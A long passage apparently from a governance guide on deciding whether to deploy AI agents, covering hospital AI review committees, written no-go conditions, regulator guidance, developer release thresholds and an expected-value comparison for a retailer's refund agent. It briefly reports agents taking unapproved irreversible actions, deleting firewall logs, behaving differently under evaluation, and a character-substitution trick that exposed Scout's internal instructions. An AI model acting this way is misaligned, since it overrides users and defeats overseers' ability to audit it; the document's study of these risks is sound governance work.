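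*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) reports ten deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment across nine applications at UW Health. The table leaves out the retirements because those systems had done their job and the hospital no longer needed them. The system that was not deployed performed too poorly for clinical use. One refusal in 11 decisions is 9%, but the true rate may be different. Some applications were older than the review process and went through a shortened version, so they may never have had a real chance of being refused. Liao and colleagues also don't say how many proposals were still under review or had been withdrawn. They call both the deployments and the non-deployment "successful", which seems a healthy way to record a refusal.

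Other figures count only the systems that passed review, so they don't show how many proposals failed. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) report in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* that Duke University's health system was managing 52 models through its oversight process for clinical algorithms. HIMSS, an association for health information technology, later reported over 25 approvals at UC Davis.

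These hospitals are probably more careful than most. Mello testified that most US healthcare organizations do little vetting of AI tools before using them, partly because vetting takes work and the law doesn't require it. An organization that doesn't review a system can still turn it down, but it's less likely to find a reason to.

Reviewers may not have the power to refuse a tool. In *AI Governance in Health Systems*, Parker, Economou and Silcox drew on a working group of six US health systems and interviews with others. They found that some committees can veto a tool, while others can only advise the executives or budget holders who decide. If a committee recommends against a tool that decision-makers consider a high priority, they may ask the committee to work out safeguards with the developer instead. According to UC Davis Health, when its committee doesn't approve a request, it explains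 its concerns and suggests remedies, and the requester can take the case to a higher committee. A count of final refusals leaves out negative decisions that were later reversed, so it understates how often reviewers objected.

### Company and government reviews

*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) reports on consultations with more than 60 companies by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on privacy and technology. Many companies had trouble getting information from the vendors of their AI systems, and it was often hard to tell whether they had reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Without a clear threshold, reviewers will find it easier to ask for another safeguard than to refuse.

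Under Article 36 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must consult its data protection authority before it processes personal data if its own assessment shows a high risk that it has not managed to reduce. The authority can give written advice or prohibit the processing. An organization can avoid the consultation by adding safeguards, dropping the project or deciding that the remaining risk is no longer high. A small number of consultations could therefore mean that organizations fixed or dropped their riskiest projects, or that they underestimated the risk. The share of consultations that end in a prohibition would not show which explanation is right, because it excludes every project that never reached the authority.

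In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave US federal agencies a year to apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment and assessing the likely impact. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

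Judging such a rule requires the number of waivers as well as the number of systems stopped. If agencies stopped 5 systems, the rule would look strict if they had waived the requirements for 2 others and lenient if they had waived them for 200. Many of the stopped systems would already have been in use, so those decisions would be rollbacks or abandonments rather than refusals of new proposals.

### Formality or early influence

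A low refusal rate has two plausible explanations. The review may be a formality, with reviewers approving almost anything. Or it may have most of its effect before the final decision, because sponsors drop weak proposals when they see the requirements and change others to meet them.

Research ethics boards, which review studies on people, rarely reject a study outright but often require changes before it can begin, which shows that the second explanation is possible. US rules allow them to approve a study, require modifications or disapprove it. Mello argues that the government could require hospitals to vet AI tools much as it requires research organizations to review studies on people. The comparison is imperfect because a study covered by the rules cannot start without the board's approval, while some hospital AI committees only advise.

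The refusal rate alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Suppose staff at each of two hospitals have 100 ideas for AI systems. Staff at the first submit all 100, and the committee refuses 5 and approves the rest unchanged. Staff at the second drop 40 ideas after reading the requirements and submit the other 60, of which the committee refuses 3 and substantially changes 30. Both committees refuse 5% of submissions, but the second hospital's review keeps 43 ideas from going live and alters 30 others.

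A recent review at Duke changed a system without refusing it. The system, Scout, answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites its sources. It resembles an agent in that it searches notes, laboratory results and other data over several steps, although what it produces is a written answer. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, describe a security review that ran from January to April 2026. Testers deliberately tried to extract data across patients and failed, but the review identified four other problems:

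- An earlier, standalone version relied on the main record system to control which patients' records a user could open, and did not enforce this itself.
- A trick that substituted unusual characters revealed more of Scout's internal instructions than the developers intended.
- One access group had more than 500 users, too many for the existing method of periodically checking who should have access.
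- Nobody could independently verify the logs of what users asked and what Scout answered.

The developers resolved all four before the wider launch. The security office approved Scout on 3 April, other oversight bodies approved it later that month, and in July Duke made it available to 8,306 eligible accounts. The review improved the system's security, but a count of refusals would not include it.

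The reviewers may not have had much freedom to refuse. More than 200 people had gained access to Scout under a research protocol by the end of 2025, and access kept expanding during the review. A refusal could have meant taking the tool away from people who already relied on it. But there was also a good case for approval, because a randomized trial had found that Scout cut task time by 37.6% without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The institute that built and operates Scout also wrote the study, and a less favourable account might have included more detail about any disagreement.

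Evidence from the other hospitals also points to some early influence. Of the 14 models UC Davis's committee approved, it sent 11 for further technical evaluation, which is more than a formality would require. HEAL-AI says it uses a "coaching model", giving teams feedback that helps them make the strongest possible case for their proposals. Coaching can make a proposal safer, but it can also teach a team to describe the same system more persuasively, and reviewers may find it harder to reject a proposal they helped improve. Early influence seems the better explanation for these hospitals, but the evidence is weak because nearly all of it comes from people involved in the reviews or in the systems under review.

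An organization could find out which explanation fits its own review by keeping better records. It would need to log the ideas that sponsors withdrew before a decision, along with their reasons, and keep the first version of each proposal to compare with the approved one. For an agent, the most useful comparison is between the permissions its sponsors requested and those it received. If nearly every agent gets what its sponsors asked for, with only a training course or a monitoring plan added, the review is probably not reducing risk much. The evidence that it reduces risk would be stronger if, for example, sponsors had requested unlimited payments for the furniture retailer's refund agent and the review had imposed a limit of $100.

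Another test would be to compare incidents after launch. If a review works, the systems it approves should cause fewer serious problems than similar systems that bypassed it. This comparison would need care, because organizations tend to send their riskiest systems to review. A more direct test would be to submit an invented proposal with a serious but realistic flaw, such as a customer service agent whose access token also lets it delete accounts, and see whether the reviewers notice. Someone senior would have to know about the test and make sure nobody built the system.

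A risk review can also discourage good ideas before anyone decides on them. A long questionnaire can deter a nurse with a useful idea more easily than a vendor with a sales team. Losing a good idea this way can do as much harm as wrongly refusing it.

### Proposals that never get an answer

Some proposals get no decision because reviewers don't reach them. Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand*, a 2025 press release, reports that hospital AI committees were receiving nearly three submissions for every two decisions they made. Most health systems received 4 to 6 new submissions a month, but half completed fewer than 3 decisions. Over three quarters had the equivalent of two or fewer full-time staff running the review process. Elion interviewed leaders at more than 20 large health systems and ran a survey. Elion helps healthcare organizations evaluate technology,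 so it benefits if they conclude they can't keep up on their own.

If a hospital's review committee receives six proposals a month and decides four, its queue grows by two a month and reaches 24 after a year. The committee would need six months to clear those proposals even if no more arrived. In the meantime, a sponsor may lose funding or interest, or staff may start using an unapproved tool.

Review capacity can be tight even at a well-resourced hospital such as Stanford. In 2024 its data science team could complete about one stage of an assessment a month, and it wanted to see three to five projects through to deployment each year. Taking four projects through all three stages would take the whole year, leaving no time for proposals that stop at the first stage. The team would then have to turn some proposals away unassessed or leave them waiting.

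A backlog, like any deferral with no date, can have the same effect as a refusal, and a useful system may wait in the queue behind a dangerous one. A committee that reports its refusal rate should also report how many proposals are waiting and how long the oldest has waited.

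## Writing down in advance what would rule an agent out

Reviewers can answer a proposal sooner if its sponsors have already written down what would make them give it up. The best time to do this is before anyone spends money on the agent. One page is enough to record the problem, how the organization handles it now, a way to handle it without AI, and the findings that would end the project. The furniture retailer's page might look like this (the figures are invented).

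| Entry | What the sponsors write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Customers wait nine days on average for a refund, and one in five calls to ask about it |
| Current handling | Two clerks check each return and release the payment. The warehouse takes six of the nine days to report that the item has arrived |
| Non-AI alternative | Warehouse staff scan the returned item, and ordinary software pays refunds under $100 at once |
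| Findings that end the project | The agent pays the wrong amount in more than 10 of 1,000 test cases, or the payment provider cannot issue a token with a spending limit by 1 March |

Sometimes the first three entries are enough to end the project. This retailer's clerks could have told the sponsors in an afternoon that an agent could save customers at most three of their nine days, because it would still have to wait for the warehouse.

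Tying this step to spending is convenient but unreliable. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* describes a city that entered a partnership at no cost. Because no money changed hands, the agreement skipped the usual checks, such as a council debate, and key officials did not know it existed. An agent can also arrive without new spending, as a free trial or a new feature in software the organization already pays for. It is better to tie the step to access, so that nobody gives an agent a credential until the page is complete.

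### Why conditions written later tend to bend

Suppose the retailer runs its trial first and decides afterwards what result would have been good enough. The agent pays the wrong amount in 3% of cases. The agent's sponsors point out that clerks make mistakes too, that most of the errors were under $5, and that half of the errors involved sofas sold in parts, which the agent could skip. All of this may be true, but nobody would have looked for these arguments if the error rate had been 0.5%.

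Having several measures to choose from makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent isn't good enough, but has a 20% chance of passing each of six reasonable tests by luck. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. Real tests overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but sponsors who pick the test after seeing the results will still approve more bad agents than those who have to name it beforehand.

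By the time of a trial, people have also put work into the agent. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, observe that teams commonly consider technical limits, such as poor data, only late in a project, when they have already invested in an idea and may be reluctant to explore others. Vague criteria can hurt good projects too. Chappidi and Singh list undefined or inappropriate success criteria among the reasons for abandoning AI systems. A team that never agreed on what would count as success will struggle to show a finance director that it has succeeded.

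One weakness of setting conditions early is that the people writing them know very little. If the retailer later learns that its clerks get 4% of refunds wrong, a 1% limit on errors could make it reject an agent that does better than they do. A reasonable rule is that someone other than the sponsors may change a condition as long as nobody has seen the results, and that the old wording stays on file. A later change counts as a new proposal and needs a new trial. Researchers running drug trials follow a stricter version, setting numerical limits before the trial begins.

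### Three kinds of no-go condition

Different kinds of no-go conditions require different evidence. A flat prohibition comes from law or policy and applies regardless of test results. A measured threshold depends on a number, such as an error rate or a cost. A missing prerequisite is something the organization lacks but needs before the agent can run, such as an owner or a usable log.

| Kind | Wording the retailer could use |
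|---|---|
| Flat prohibition | "No agent will reject a customer's refund claim. Test results do not affect this rule, and only the board can change it." |
| Measured threshold | "The finance department will choose 1,000 past claims that the developers have not seen. The project ends if the agent pays the wrong amount in more than 10 of them, or if the cost per refund, including checking by clerks, exceeds $4." |
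| Missing prerequisite | "The agent gets no access to live payments until a named manager answers for it, a log that it cannot alter records every action, and staff can cancel any payment within 24 hours. If any of these is missing on 1 March, the project ends." |

Flat prohibitions suit cases where no test score would change the decision. The Minneapolis city council, for example, banned facial recognition throughout the city government, so a department there would gain nothing by showing that its system was accurate. The American Civil Liberties Union cited this ban in a letter in which it also urged organizations to publish limits that they will keep to even where the law allows more (ACLU, 2022).

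CommonSpirit Health, a US system of 150 hospitals, always requires a clinician between any AI tool and any patient for autonomous diagnosis or action, according to *Avoiding Missteps*, an article from the American Hospital Association. This rule excludes an agent that changes a patient's dose by itself, however well it performs in tests. WellSpan Health, another hospital system, has an agent called ANNA that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month with no clinician present, reminding people about overdue care and monitoring safety. Whether CommonSpirit's rule would allow ANNA depends on whether a phone call counts as an "action", so an organization that copies the rule should list the actions it covers.

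The rule also assumes that the clinician checks the agent's suggestions. People who approve a machine's suggestions all day tend to start trusting them, which researchers call automation bias. A clinician who approves every suggestion within two seconds is probably not reading them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond.

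CommonSpirit also tries to guard against excessive caution. Its 25-member governance committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, and its dashboard tracks 260 active tools. The dashboard shows those figures beside the number of people who died in the parking lots and garages of North American hospitals last year, which was 120. According to AHA, the point is that risk is everywhere in healthcare, and that treating AI as uniquely dangerous while ignoring its potential is also a failure.

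The message is fair, but the number is weak support for it. No death in a garage resulted from a committee refusing an AI tool, and the number doesn't measure how dangerous the 260 tools are. An estimate of the harm caused by the 17 refusals would be more useful. For instance, CommonSpirit uses a tool that flags patients who should be screened for lung or colon cancer. If the committee had refused it, the dashboard should include the cancers that doctors found late as a result.

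An organization can prohibit some of an agent's actions and allow the rest. Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose case study appears in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. Dayos sells the platform behind the agent, so it benefits if the arrangement looks good. Even so, banning the agent from the riskiest tenth of requests is less likely to be unjustified than banning it entirely.

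Some prohibitions cover too much. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) offers sample statements of risk appetite for departments to adapt, at five levels from "averse" to "eager". At the averse level, a department has no appetite for any AI project that could face a legal challenge, "even if highly unlikely to be successful". Almost any project that affects the public could face one, so a department that adopted this wording would have to refuse nearly every project or, more probably, would ignore the rule.

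### Thresholds and prerequisites in practice

A measured threshold needs to specify how many cases the test will use, who chooses them and what counts as an error, as the retailer's wording does. Otherwise, sponsors could settle each of these later in the agent's favour. The number of cases matters because an agent that makes no errors in a trial of 100 refunds could still have a true error rate of almost 3%.

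Even a small test can catch a very bad system. Kawakami and colleagues recount that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a fraud detection system called MiDAS for over two years before realizing that more than 90% of its flags were false. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of people. At a 90% error rate, a check of 20 flagged claims would have found about 18 false flags. A condition such as "stop if more than 2 of the first 20 flags are wrong" would almost certainly have ended the project in its first week.

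A failed test is stronger evidence about an agent than a passed one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber security agencies, warns that agents may behave differently while being evaluated. It adds that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. A retailer could therefore treat a result above its limit as a final rejection, and a result below it as permission for only a small live trial.

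Missing prerequisites are the easiest conditions to check, and an organization can find them without running a trial. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants teams to decide before deployment who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. If any of these responsibilities has no named person, that is a reason not to deploy. The NCSC also considers an agent not ready if the organization cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

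A log is reliable evidence only if the agent cannot change it. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad permission to write files, so it does both and destroys the evidence. The guidance recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs. Logs can also grow so large and repetitive that staff cannot find what matters. A good check is to ask someone outside the project to reconstruct one test case from the log alone.

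An action that nobody can undo may look trivial in the proposal. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. IMDA explains reversibility by noting that an agent can easily reschedule an internal meeting but cannot take back an email to someone outside the organization. Sponsors should write down how staff would undo each action on the list.

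If a prerequisite such as a log is missing, the organization also needs to set a deadline for supplying it and end the project if the deadline is missed, so that the project isn't deferred indefinitely.

### Official guidance on when not to use an agent

The strictest official advice comes from cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, in joint guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether to reduce or eliminate a low-value process instead of automating it. The retailer might find, for example, that having clerks check refunds under $10 costs more than it saves.

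Taken literally, this advice excludes the refund agent, which moves money and reads customers' records. It would also exclude many agents already in use. In Sinch's survey, 62% of organizations had live customer-facing agents, so many evidently apply a different standard. The agencies do not define "low-risk", and they seem to expect some organizations to use agents for riskier work, because the same guidance explains how to approve high-stakes actions. The advice isn't binding, and it is most useful as a default, where sponsors have to explain why their agent should be an exception.

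The agencies have since repeated the message. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) restated the limit for individual users in August, after the waiting-list incident. On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorized actions, the NCSC published interim advice that formal guidance will later replace. It recommends that firms first assess how much autonomy a system needs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also tells organizations not to rely on prompts alone to control an agent, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. This is relevant to no-go conditions because a sponsor should not be able to satisfy a prerequisite by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions.

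Singapore's framework is more permissive and sets no general limit on the tasks agents may do. The government launched it in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA asks organizations to weigh risks against benefits and warns that not every use suits an agent. Some work, such as the retailer's barcode scan, is better left to a deterministic workflow, meaning ordinary software that follows the same fixed steps every time.

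IMDA's risk factors help show when an agent should be ruled out. Some affect how much damage a mistake would do, such as access to sensitive data, permission to change records, and whether staff can reverse the change. Others affect how likely a mistake is, such as the complexity of the task and the agent's freedom to choose its own steps. An agent that scores badly on both kinds is a natural candidate for refusal. IMDA also gives specific advice about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls. It advises against using OpenClaw unmodified in mission-critical environments, including systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

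Like NIST's framework, the UK toolkit, published in September 2026, lists avoidance among the ways to treat a risk. Avoidance usually fits when both the potential impact and the cost of mitigation are too high. The toolkit's examples of avoidance include incident response plans, ways to switch off a running system, and privacy techniques, but none is a decision not to build. The toolkit covers that decision under a different heading, on systems that fail to deliver the expected benefits. There it advises departments to have a policy for determining whether AI is the right tool and to involve stakeholders in deciding whether to pursue it at all. In a passage reproduced by New Business, a UK business publication, the NCSC more directly asks organizations to consider whether they really need AI, or could simplify, remove or automate the process in a lower-risk way.

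The toolkit's scoring method is another reason to write separate no-go conditions. It multiplies likelihood by impact, as in the method NIST describes, but teams score each from 1 to 5. A 4% chance of losing £5 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, because any likelihood under 5% gets a 1. A 65% chance of losing £30,000 scores 4 × 2 = 8. The second risk scores higher, although its expected loss is about £20,000, compared with £200,000 for the first. Teams may weight the scores, but a condition that names the catastrophic outcome is safer than relying on them.

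Written limits can also help teams that want to deploy agents. According to the toolkit, teams without a clear risk appetite will keep running into obstacles that eventually stifle innovation. A sponsor who knows the limits can design an agent that stays within them, and a reviewer who knows them has less reason to refuse out of vague unease.

### Deciding whether to build at all

The ACLU's letter responded to the August 2022 draft of NIST's framework. The ACLU acknowledged that the draft mentioned go/no-go decisions, but argued that it gave too little guidance on whether to build or deploy a system at all. Parts of the draft treated stopping as a drastic measure, and its diagram of an AI system's life showed no point at which a project could be abandoned. In the ACLU's view, ending a project may often be routine, because the system turns out to be unworkable, too expensive or slightly worse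 than a simpler alternative.

The letter proposed that organizations keep a record of the alternatives they considered, including those without AI, and of how they chose between them. It also proposed that they publicly list the conditions under which they would end the project, plan how to shut it down, and hold a "premortem", an exercise in which a team imagines that its system has failed and works out why. A premortem is a practical way to find no-go conditions. If someone at the retailer says, "It failed because customers learned to trick it into paying twice", the team can write a threshold for duplicate payments and test the agent against it.

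Publishing the conditions would make them harder to change quietly, but it could also help people who want to attack the agent. A fraudster, for example, would like to know how many false claims a retailer will tolerate. Publishing the kind of condition but keeping the exact figure private may be a fair compromise.

The final version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, still lets each organization set its own threshold for stopping. The ACLU doubted that better guidance would be enough, because it thought it unrealistic to expect companies under a voluntary framework to decide whether to seek profit from a tool they had already invested in. This is also a reason to write down the conditions that would rule out an agent before investing in it.

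*Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and design activities with 16 people who make decisions about AI in US public agencies. Chappidi and Singh highlight its finding that pressure from external organizations critically influenced the agencies' decisions. The decision-makers also wanted practical help with involving frontline workers and the communities that a system would affect. An agency can therefore adopt a tool without hearing from the people who know the current process best.

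The *Situate AI Guidebook* is meant to provide that help. Over eight months, Kawakami and colleagues worked with 32 people from four public agencies and three community advocacy groups. They included agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and advocates, some of whom help parents deal with the child welfare system. The researchers asked them what an agency should discuss before going ahead with a proposed AI tool but usually doesn't. The resulting guidebook has 132 questions on four topics: the goals and intended use, the social and legal issues, the limits of the data and model, and the organization's governance.

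Participants were drawn to questions that could reveal disagreement, such as what problem the tool would solve and what a fair decision would mean. Asking these questions can end a project early. For example, an agency's leaders may want a tool to save staff time, while its caseworkers say the delays come from a shortage of foster homes. An accuracy test would not reveal that disagreement.

Answering the guidebook's 132 questions at five minutes each would take 11 hours, which is hard to justify for a small proposal. The agencies were still planning pilots when Kawakami and colleagues wrote, so the study shows what participants thought an agency should discuss, but not whether the discussion leads to better decisions. For most agents, an organization could sensibly pick the ten or so questions most likely to change the decision and put them to at least one person who does the work now.

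### Release thresholds at AI developers

AI developers face a related decision when they consider releasing a new model. Several have published safety frameworks that name capabilities that require certain safeguards before release. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability each for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

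Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys such a model. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could open up unprecedented ways to cause severe harm, and OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

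The rule blocks release when a model crosses a measured threshold and the required safeguards are not ready. OpenAI can release the model once they are. The word "sufficiently" leaves much to judgement. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would have to say so publicly and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

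Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Its main argument was that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also argued that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

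Critics see this as a condition that failed when it began to matter. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organizers cite the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the commitment, and a promise to pause only if rivals do too offers little protection in a race. But the critics' case is weaker if pausing alone would have left the risk unchanged, which neither side can test.

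Anthropic's argument mostly does not apply to an organization deciding whether to deploy an agent. If one developer holds back a dangerous model, another may release something similar, and the public faces the same danger. But the retailer can spare its customers the risks of a refund agent by refusing to deploy one, whatever other shops do. A sponsor who says "our competitors are doing it" may have a good point about lost business, but competitors' use of agents is not a reason to think this one is safer.

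Developers can also limit who gets a model. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is restricted, but organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access, and approved users can do work that Fable's safeguards might block. The safety of this arrangement depends on how well Anthropic vets applicants and on whether Fable's safeguards hold for everyone else.

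## Comparing an agent with its alternatives

An agent can meet every written condition and still be the wrong choice, because something simpler may do the same job for less. To find out, an organization needs to compare the agent's savings, ordinary errors and rare disasters with those of the alternatives on a single scale. The usual scale is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Stanford's FURM assessments include simulations and financial projections that cover part of this comparison.

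### A worked example

Suppose an online retailer handles 200,000 refund requests a year, and staff decide all of them. (All figures here are invented.) The retailer is considering three options. An autonomous agent would decide every request and pay the refunds it approved. A drafting agent would prepare each refund for staff to approve. A fixed rule, written in ordinary software, would immediately pay small requests, which make up half the total, and leave the rest to staff.

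| Per year, compared with the current process | Autonomous agent | Drafting agent | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | $600,000 | $300,000 | $350,000 |
| Extra wrong payments | −$120,000 | $0 | Included in costs |
| Costs | −$250,000 | −$150,000 | −$50,000 |
| Net before any rare failure | $230,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected loss from a rare failure | −$150,000 | −$25,000 | $0 |
| **Net** | **$80,000** | **$125,000** | **$300,000** |

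The autonomous agent handles 200,000 requests a year and saves $3 of staff time on each, or $600,000. It pays the wrong amount 1 percentage point more often than staff do, and these 2,000 extra errors cost $60 each, or $120,000. The agent also costs $250,000 a year to run and monitor, which leaves a net saving of $230,000.

In the rare failure, an attacker takes control of the agent, approves thousands of false claims and copies customers' payment details, which would cost the retailer $5 million. The break-even probability is 4.6% ($230,000 divided by $5 million). If the yearly chance of the failure is higher, the agent loses money on average. The retailer's security team puts the chance at 3%, so the expected loss is $150,000 and the agent is worth $80,000 a year.

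The fixed rule is worth almost four times as much as the autonomous agent, though the board would approve the agent if it compared it only with the current process. The board should therefore choose the rule first, then consider whether to add an agent for the other 100,000 requests. On those, the autonomous agent would save $300,000 but make an extra $60,000 in wrong payments. It would still cost $250,000, because monitoring and maintenance cost about the same at half the volume, so it would lose $10,000 a year before counting rare failures. The drafting agent would save $150,000, cost $150,000 and have the same $25,000 expected loss, so it would lose $25,000. Since either agent would lose money, the retailer should adopt only the rule.

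The retailer needs some basis for the 3%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits expected loss into the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm at the chosen level of automation, and the severity of the harm. Suppose an attacker would gain control of the retailer's agent in 5% of years. If the agent pays refunds by itself, the attack causes harm in 60% of those cases, or 3% of years. The drafting agent has less access and a person approves each payment, so the attack causes harm in only 10% of cases, or 0.5% of years. Splitting the estimate this way shows that spending limits and faster alarms can reduce the risk even if the model doesn't improve.

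Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software update reactivated old code. The firm lost almost $10 million a minute, so at that rate a halt after five minutes would have kept the loss near $50 million. They also infer from the size of the loss that the update had about a 98% chance of failing. This doesn't follow, because it treats the actual loss as the average loss, and a single failure can't show that the update was almost certain to fail.

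### Which assumptions would reverse the answer

The case against the drafting agent is weak. The agent would be worth adding to the rule if the vendor cut the yearly cost from $150,000 to less than $125,000, or if the rule could handle only 40% of requests. In the second case, the agent would save $180,000 on the other 120,000 requests, against $175,000 in costs and expected losses.

The case against the autonomous agent is much stronger. It loses money on the remaining requests even if the chance of a rare failure is zero, so better safeguards alone would not make it worth deploying. If that chance is 3%, the agent would stop losing money only if its yearly cost fell below $90,000 or the number of requests left after the rule rose from 100,000 to about 167,000.

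The rule could also cost more than expected if customers learn the limit and submit false claims just below it. These claims would have to cost an extra $175,000 a year before the retailer did better by dropping the rule and using the drafting agent for everything.

The drafting agent's figures assume that staff catch its mistakes. Approving a draft costs the retailer $1.50 more per refund than letting the agent pay. If approval prevents one wrong payment in every hundred refunds, the retailer spends $150 to prevent an error that costs $60, so ordinary errors alone don't justify approval. The drafting agent still beats the autonomous one in the table because it is also cheaper to run and less exposed to the rare failure. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests agents on real labour-market tasks, applies similar reasoning to tasks of different value. AI alone has the highest expected value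 for low-value tasks, a person working with AI does better as the stakes rise, and a person alone does best when failure is most costly. The thresholds between these options are conceptual, so each organization has to work out its own.

Approval may also add less than it seems to. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who neglect correlation, meaning they overlook how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. When the overlap is severe, using the AI alone is better in this model as soon as the AI is more capable than the person, although a person who combined the two sources correctly would always add something. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that the retailer's clerk adds little by agreeing with the agent after reading the same order record, unless the clerk can also learn something the agent doesn't know, for example by telephoning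 the warehouse.

### What a pilot can and cannot show

A pilot can measure ordinary errors. If the agent gets 3% of refunds wrong, a pilot of 3,000 refunds will include about 90 errors, and the retailer can be fairly confident that the true rate is between 2.4% and 3.6%. That range still leaves the yearly cost of wrong payments uncertain by about $72,000 in either direction, nearly as much as the agent's net value. A pilot four times as large would halve the uncertainty.

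Rare failures are much harder to measure. If each case independently has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" for medicine in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* repeats it for surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

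At 200,000 refunds a year, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 200 failures a year, so the clean pilot provides almost no reassurance about the $5 million failure. To show that the yearly chance of such a failure is below the 4.6% break-even, the retailer would need to process about 13 million refunds without one, which would take 65 years.

If a cautious reviewer used the upper limit as the estimate, the retailer would expect to lose $1 billion a year, and no pilot of a realistic size could justify an agent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using these limits to be conservative can backfire in later decision calculations. They recommend being candid and using all the available information. For the retailer, this includes incidents at other companies, what the agent's token permits, and how often criminals already attack its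 website.

Without such information, the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. After 3,000 cases without a failure, one standard way of representing ignorance gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 3,002, and another gives 1 in 6,002.

The upper limit is also a poor way to compare options. If the autonomous agent has 3,000 clean cases and the drafting agent has 1,000, the drafting agent's limit is three times as high just because its pilot was shorter. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such comparisons can be incoherent and that combining several of these limits compounds their pessimism.

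Attacks break the assumption that cases are independent. Once a criminal finds a wording that works, they can submit the same false claim a thousand times, and others can copy it. The damage can also spread beyond one company. Insurers worry that one shared model or event could cause losses at many customers at once, according to PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* (2026). The retailer should therefore hire people to attack the agent and treat any success as a fault to fix, because counting it as one failure among 3,000 cases would greatly understate the risk.

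Researchers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query will produce a particular bad behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can forecast risks at up to about a thousand times as many queries as they tested. For a pilot of 3,000 refunds, that would cover 15 years of the retailer's requests. But testers have to specify the behaviour they are looking for, and a forecast based on ordinary requests may not hold for requests from an attacker.

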